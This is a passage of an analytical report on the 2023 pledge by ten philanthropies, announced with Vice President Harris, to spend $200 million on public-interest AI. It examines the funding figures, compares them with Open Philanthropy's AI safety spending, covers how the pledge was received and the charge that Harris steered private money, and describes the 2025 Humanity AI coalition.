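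Mozilla's figures are harder to use. *Mozilla's AI Funding Principles* (Mozilla Foundation, November 2023) refers to five years and $75 million of AI "grantmaking", but a few paragraphs later it puts Mozilla's grants over the same five years at "over $20 million". The larger number probably includes Mozilla's own programs, because the examples of grantmaking include Common Voice and Mozilla's annual festival. If Mozilla reported one of these numbers to the coalition, it accounted for either about a tenth or more than a third of the $200 million. A generous definition of "invested" could also include the $35 million venture fund Mozilla launched in November 2022 and the $30 million it put into an AI company, Mozilla.ai, the following March.

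Omidyar's $30 million raises a similar problem. Its recipients included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the research group AI Now, and Humane Intelligence, which organizes public tests of AI models. But some of the money was for venture capital funds backing companies in fields such as medical diagnosis, chip design and electric-car batteries. If those companies do well, Omidyar could make a profit, which it can't do with a grant.

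Ford publishes its grants individually. Besides the money for the Algorithmic Justice League, its 2023 records include $400,000 to Partnership on AI, which brings companies and nonprofits together; $250,000 to the European AI Fund; and $200,000 to a working group on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study. These four are only examples, and they total $2.18 million. The pledge does not appear in any of the records.

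The only traceable figure for the Kapor Foundation is a $25 million commitment to equity in AI, which it made jointly with the Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation in May 2024. The San Francisco Foundation was not one of the ten. PR Newswire's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024) presented the commitment as a response to an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It is unclear whether any of the money also counted toward the London pledge.

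The $200 million probably covers several years of spending, or counts the full value of multiyear grants. Mozilla was spending about $20 million a year, Ford's technology program $14 million and Heising-Simons $3 million, or $37 million together. If the $200 million was a single year's spending, the other seven foundations must have averaged about $23 million each, more than Mozilla, which had made AI its main focus. That seems unlikely for funders such as the Wallace Global Fund. This estimate is shaky because Ford's budget figure dates from 2021 and seems to leave out separate multiyear funds of $50 million and $38 million.

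Without a breakdown, nobody outside the coalition can check the total or see which of the five priorities got most of it. Some money could also have been counted twice. For example, Ford and Mozilla run a fellowship program together, and if Ford paid Mozilla for part of it, both could have included the same dollars. Outsiders also can't tell whether the pledge led the ten foundations to spend more, because that would require knowing what they spent before it.

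### Open Philanthropy and other funders outside the group

Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the most conspicuous absence from the ten. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally on the online forum LessWrong, put its AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023 and described it as probably the largest such funder in the world. The tally covered work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and deliberately excluded fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, which made up most of what the ten foundations were funding.

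Funding for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, shows the difference in emphasis. In May 2023 the group published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy gave it about $4 million for general support that year, and in October another $1.87 million to cover roughly one more year of operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023). Together the two grants were almost twice what Heising-Simons reported for its whole technology fund on 1 November, and about three times the $1.9 million or more that the Algorithmic Justice League had received from five foundations by July.

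Open Philanthropy's other grantees included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. The ten foundations favored civil rights groups, unions, journalists and researchers who audit AI systems already in use. The full title of their fourth priority includes "interpretability", which Open Philanthropy's grantees used to mean working out what happens inside an AI model. But the projects the ten listed under that priority were about bias, corporate accountability and monopoly, and none involved that kind of research.

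Some of the ten foundations were openly impatient with talk of extinction. Sears, who directs MacArthur's technology program, wrote in *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance* that industry leaders were warning of existential risks from technology they were "eagerly creating" and hoped to profit from. Omidyar commissioned focus groups before choosing its projects, and according to Axios, the participants wanted racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property prioritized over existential risk.

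But the division was not absolute. Ford's grant to the policy working group covered "near- and long-term harms". In *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), Michele Lawrence Jawando of the Omidyar Network welcomed the pledge as a way to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy counted the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order among the events to which its grantees had contributed. The order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as the most advanced models.

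The two totals don't show whether the ten foundations were spending far more than Open Philanthropy, because the period the $200 million covered is missing. If it covered one year, they outspent Open Philanthropy by more than four to one. Spread over five years, it would come to $40 million a year, slightly less than Open Philanthropy alone spent on AI safety in 2023.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor the White House seems to have explained why Open Philanthropy was not part of the pledge, and the difference in priorities is not enough to establish the reason. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped pay for both Gebru's institute and Buolamwini's group, was also missing, as was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. In December 2023, the McGovern foundation announced $66.4 million for 148 organizations working on AI and data, equal to about a third of the pledge (*Foundation awards $66.4 million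 to advance AI and data solutions*, 2023).

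## How the pledge was received and what followed

The pledge drew much less attention than the speech in which Harris announced it. Most of the praise came from the funders, and the only sustained criticism came from a conservative news service. The funders do not appear to have reported on the network and the meeting they promised. In October 2025, six of the ten foundations joined a larger coalition, Humanity AI, which has a pooled fund and publishes its grants.

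### Praise from the funders and brief notices in the press

Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, welcomed Harris's leadership and said her announcement built on "years of work" by groups Ford already supported. Laleh Ispahani, who ran the American arm of the Open Society Foundations, thanked the White House and compared AI with social media, saying a failure to regulate social media had harmed children and eroded democracy. Jawando of the Omidyar Network called Harris's leadership "deeply needed and appreciated".

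Two other leaders commented on the work without mentioning Harris. J. Bob Alotta, quoted in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023), criticized a "harmful status quo" that puts profit before people and centralizes power. Raman of Heising-Simons told Cino and Perkins that the initiative was "an important step in the right direction".

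All five spoke for institutions that had just joined the pledge, so their approval is weak evidence that it was a good idea. Their announcements are more useful for showing what each foundation thought it had joined. The Kapor Foundation wanted the effort to work "in tandem" with Biden's executive order, so that government and philanthropy would both advance equity in AI. It named 18 organizations it already supported, including the NAACP, Consumer Reports' digital lab and the Federation of American Scientists. Mozilla said it would keep running its existing projects.

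The philanthropy press mostly reported the pledge as news. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed it first in a roundup of recent grants, above $148 million in emergency aid for Israel. The NonProfit Times noted that details of how the money would be distributed were missing. It also quoted a long passage on AI's benefits and harms from the foundations' joint statement, but attributed it to the administration. The mistake is understandable, since the White House and the foundations published similar announcements on the same day.

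General news outlets gave the pledge even less space. The Hill covered it in one sentence, which described the $200 million as money "the administration has secured". That wording gave the White House credit for grants that the foundations had mostly, and perhaps entirely, already committed.

Members of Congress, scholars and the foundations' grantees seem to have said almost nothing in public about the pledge itself. They had little to discuss, since Congress had nothing to vote on, charities had no fund to apply to and researchers had no breakdown of the money to analyze.

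The pledge was also quickly forgotten. In February 2025 *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* published a long history of AI philanthropy, *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, which did not mention the pledge even though Omidyar had been one of its ten funders. The article did cover a $26 million AI ethics initiative that Omidyar had helped to fund by 2017, and it quoted the Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, on the need for "seat belts and catalytic converters" for AI. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told the Chronicle that most of philanthropy was "doing the wrong thing right now" by rushing to fund AI adoption when it should put safety testing first.

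### The attack from the right

On the day of the speech the Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative news service, described the pledge as an initiative of "left-wing megadonors". It reported that Soros had given about $179 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans in the 2022 midterm cycle, and that Omidyar had given $250,000 to NeverTrump PAC in 2016. It also listed grants unrelated to AI, including $10 million from Open Society to the Voter Registration Project, which calls itself nonpartisan but, according to the article, had aimed to help Democrats win in 2020.

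These facts show that some of Harris's partners had strong political loyalties, but they are poor evidence about the $200 million. Soros and Omidyar made the donations to Democrats and to NeverTrump PAC as individuals, and the article did not identify any AI grant to a party or campaign. It also offered no evidence about Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor, Mozilla or Wallace, which made up half the group.

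In a second article, the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the administration was "enlisting" philanthropies that had backed efforts to suppress content online. It returned to the subject in January 2024 with *White House Huddles With Groups Funded By Left-Wing Orgs*, which traced the funding of seven of the advocacy groups that Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, had met to discuss competition in AI. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had received $200,000 from the Omidyar Network in 2023 and $600,000 from Open Society in 2022. AI Now had support from Ford, Open Society and Omidyar.

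The January article accused the donors' grantees of shaping White House policy, nearly the opposite of November's accusation that the White House was using the donors. Both could be true. The January article had firmer evidence, because the groups had taken the money and attended the meeting, but it did not show that they changed any policy or that their funders told them what to say. One of the seven, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had also received money from Mark Zuckerberg's Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, so its funders did not all come from the same camp.

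The funding matters for judging how the speech was received, because some of the warmest praise for Harris came from a group with financial ties to one of her partners. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the letter of thanks to Harris in November 2023, was among the seven, and the Omidyar Network was one of its funders. The letter's signers had campaigned on the same issues before the speech, though, so their praise can be explained without the funding.

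### Whether Harris was steering private money

The main political objection to the pledge is that a sitting vice president was encouraging private foundations to spend their money on her administration's agenda, and some of those foundations fund groups whose job is to criticize the government. This objection doesn't depend on which party the donors preferred.

Harris (2023) acknowledged in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that civil society groups "hold the public and private sectors to account". Moments later she announced that ten philanthropies had "committed to join us". Suppose a small charity investigates facial recognition at federal agencies and gets most of its budget from one of the ten. If that philanthropy values its good relations with the vice president, the charity may soften a report that embarrasses her, even if nobody asks it to.

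Harris's own words give the objection some support. She said the foundations had acted "in response to my call", and the White House listed the pledge among its "new U.S. initiatives", with priorities "laid out by the Vice President". The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* similarly described the initiative as bringing the foundations' grantmaking into line with her "framework". Inside Philanthropy also reported that the administration had invited Heising-Simons to join.

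The best evidence against the objection is that all ten foundations kept control of their grants and that members, including Heising-Simons, were already funding this work. No money passed through the government, and the announcements set no penalty for a foundation that ignored the priorities.

The foundations may well have influenced Harris rather than the reverse. She may have taken part of her agenda, such as the example of biased facial recognition, from a field they had helped to build.

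Democrats also used the same method elsewhere, as with the $25 million commitment that followed Governor Newsom's executive order. In July 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024) combined promises from government, academia and civil society in another joint announcement. The practice may still be harmful, but because it is common, the London pledge looks less like a special arrangement with Harris.

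Nobody seems to have found a foundation that dropped a program, or made a grant it would otherwise have refused, because of Harris's list, which would prove that the list steered funding. The closest case is Omidyar's $30 million in December 2023. The foundation tied that money to the White House initiative, but it had used its own focus groups to help choose the projects.

So the objection is stronger as a complaint about political credit than about money. Ten respected foundations publicly associated themselves with a Democratic vice president a year before an election, and she presented their existing spending as an answer to her call. The risk to watchdog groups was real enough that the foundations should have explained how they would protect their grantees' independence, but they did not do so in their joint statement.

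### The promised network and the 2024 meeting

The ten foundations had hoped for new members as well as the network and the 2024 meeting. Harris called on more civil society organizations to join. Ford and Kapor both wanted more funders, and Kapor published an email address for those interested.

None of the ten foundations appears to have announced an eleventh member or published anything in the network's name. Inside Philanthropy listed the same ten when it described the coalition in early 2024. There also seems to be no public account of the meeting to review progress, though it may have taken place, since funders often meet in private. But the meeting would have been the natural time to publish what the $200 million had paid for, and the foundations don't seem to have done that either.

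Two events in June 2024 could be mistaken for it. On 11 June Mozilla, the European AI & Society Fund and the Global Philanthropy Project held a summit in Amsterdam for more than 50 funders. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *It's About People*, the hosts wanted to connect technology funders with those working on human rights and on social and environmental justice. Much of the day was for newcomers. Speakers reassured foundations that they could start without technical expertise, and the hosts urged them to stop making grantees spend so much time distinguishing themselves from similar groups.

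The hosts' account does not mention Harris, the pledge or the five priorities. It names only one of the ten foundations, Mozilla. The summit brought in journalists, artists and activists as well as funders, as the promised meeting was supposed to, but there is no good reason to treat the two as the same event.

The Heising-Simons Foundation held its own Technology and Society Summit later that month. The foundation's notice gave totals for its own grants and did not present the summit as a meeting of the ten foundations that made the pledge.

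### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. Six came from the 2023 group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The other four were the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund, also from the 2023 group, did not join and don't seem to have explained why.

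| | The 2023 pledge | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than $200 million | $500 million |
| Period | Not stated | Five years |
| Announced by | Harris and the foundations | The foundations |
| Priorities | Democracy and rights; innovation in the public interest; workers; transparency and accountability; international rules | Democracy; education; humanities and culture; labor and the economy; security |
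| Method | Aligned grantmaking | Aligned grantmaking and a pooled fund |
| Open applications | None announced | $10 million call in September 2026 |

The priorities changed with the membership. Education, which Lumina funds, and the humanities, which Mellon funds, now have their own headings, and international rules no longer have one. The MacArthur Foundation defined security broadly enough to include automated decisions about credit as well as driverless cars, so that heading still covers some of the earlier concern with accountability.

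The new coalition also had a different relationship with the government. Jawando, by then president of the Omidyar Network, said in AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* that the funders saw a need for more money and collaboration because of the technology companies' influence and the Trump administration's regulatory rollbacks. The six were still funding work on democracy and workers nine months after Harris left office, which counts against the idea that they had been following her lead but doesn't rule out that they simply prefer Democratic policies.

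Humanity AI averages $100 million a year. The 2023 pledge specified no time period, so it is impossible to tell whether this is an increase. If the $200 million were spread over two years, the annual rate would be the same.

Outsiders can trace some of the money. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants and listed eight recipients whose awards add up to that sum, including $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. But it is unclear how much of the aligned funding was new. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told AP that as part of the effort the foundation was increasing its existing grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists.

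The pooled fund is easier to check. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for donors, runs it, and the first grants came on 12 May 2026. The headline of the Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) overstates them somewhat, because $10 million was for a future call for proposals and had no recipients yet. The other $8 million went to 12 organizations. Ten received $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The remaining $3 million was for AI Civics, a program led by the research group Data & Society in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America. The program will bring people together in local libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

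At least five of the 12 grantees had already received support from members of the 2023 group by early 2024: AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI and TechEquity, which campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects. The pool gave these groups another source of money, but it had not yet done much to reach organizations the foundations didn't already know.

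Humanity AI (2026) opened a call for proposals on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, described the call as an invitation to "the communities living with AI's consequences". Under the *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), American nonprofits could request between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years. The call covered education, labor and the arts, but not democracy or security. It also excluded projects that mainly taught people to use AI, promoted particular tools or did research without community action.

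A teacher-run charity that wants to draft rules for AI in local schools could submit a single application to Humanity AI, which was not possible under the 2023 pledge. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

Neither Humanity AI's own announcements nor AP's report calls the coalition the successor to the London pledge. AP's report does not mention Harris or the $200 million, though it compares Humanity AI with another coalition, in which funders including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and others. The foundations may have thought that a link to Harris would not help them under Trump, or they may have regarded Humanity AI as a new project.

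Humanity AI is very likely in part a continuation of the 2023 pledge, because the two share members, grantees and themes. MacArthur and Omidyar, which lead Humanity AI, both promised in 2023 to coordinate their grants with other funders. They have not said that they learned the value of a pooled fund and a published list of grants from that experience.
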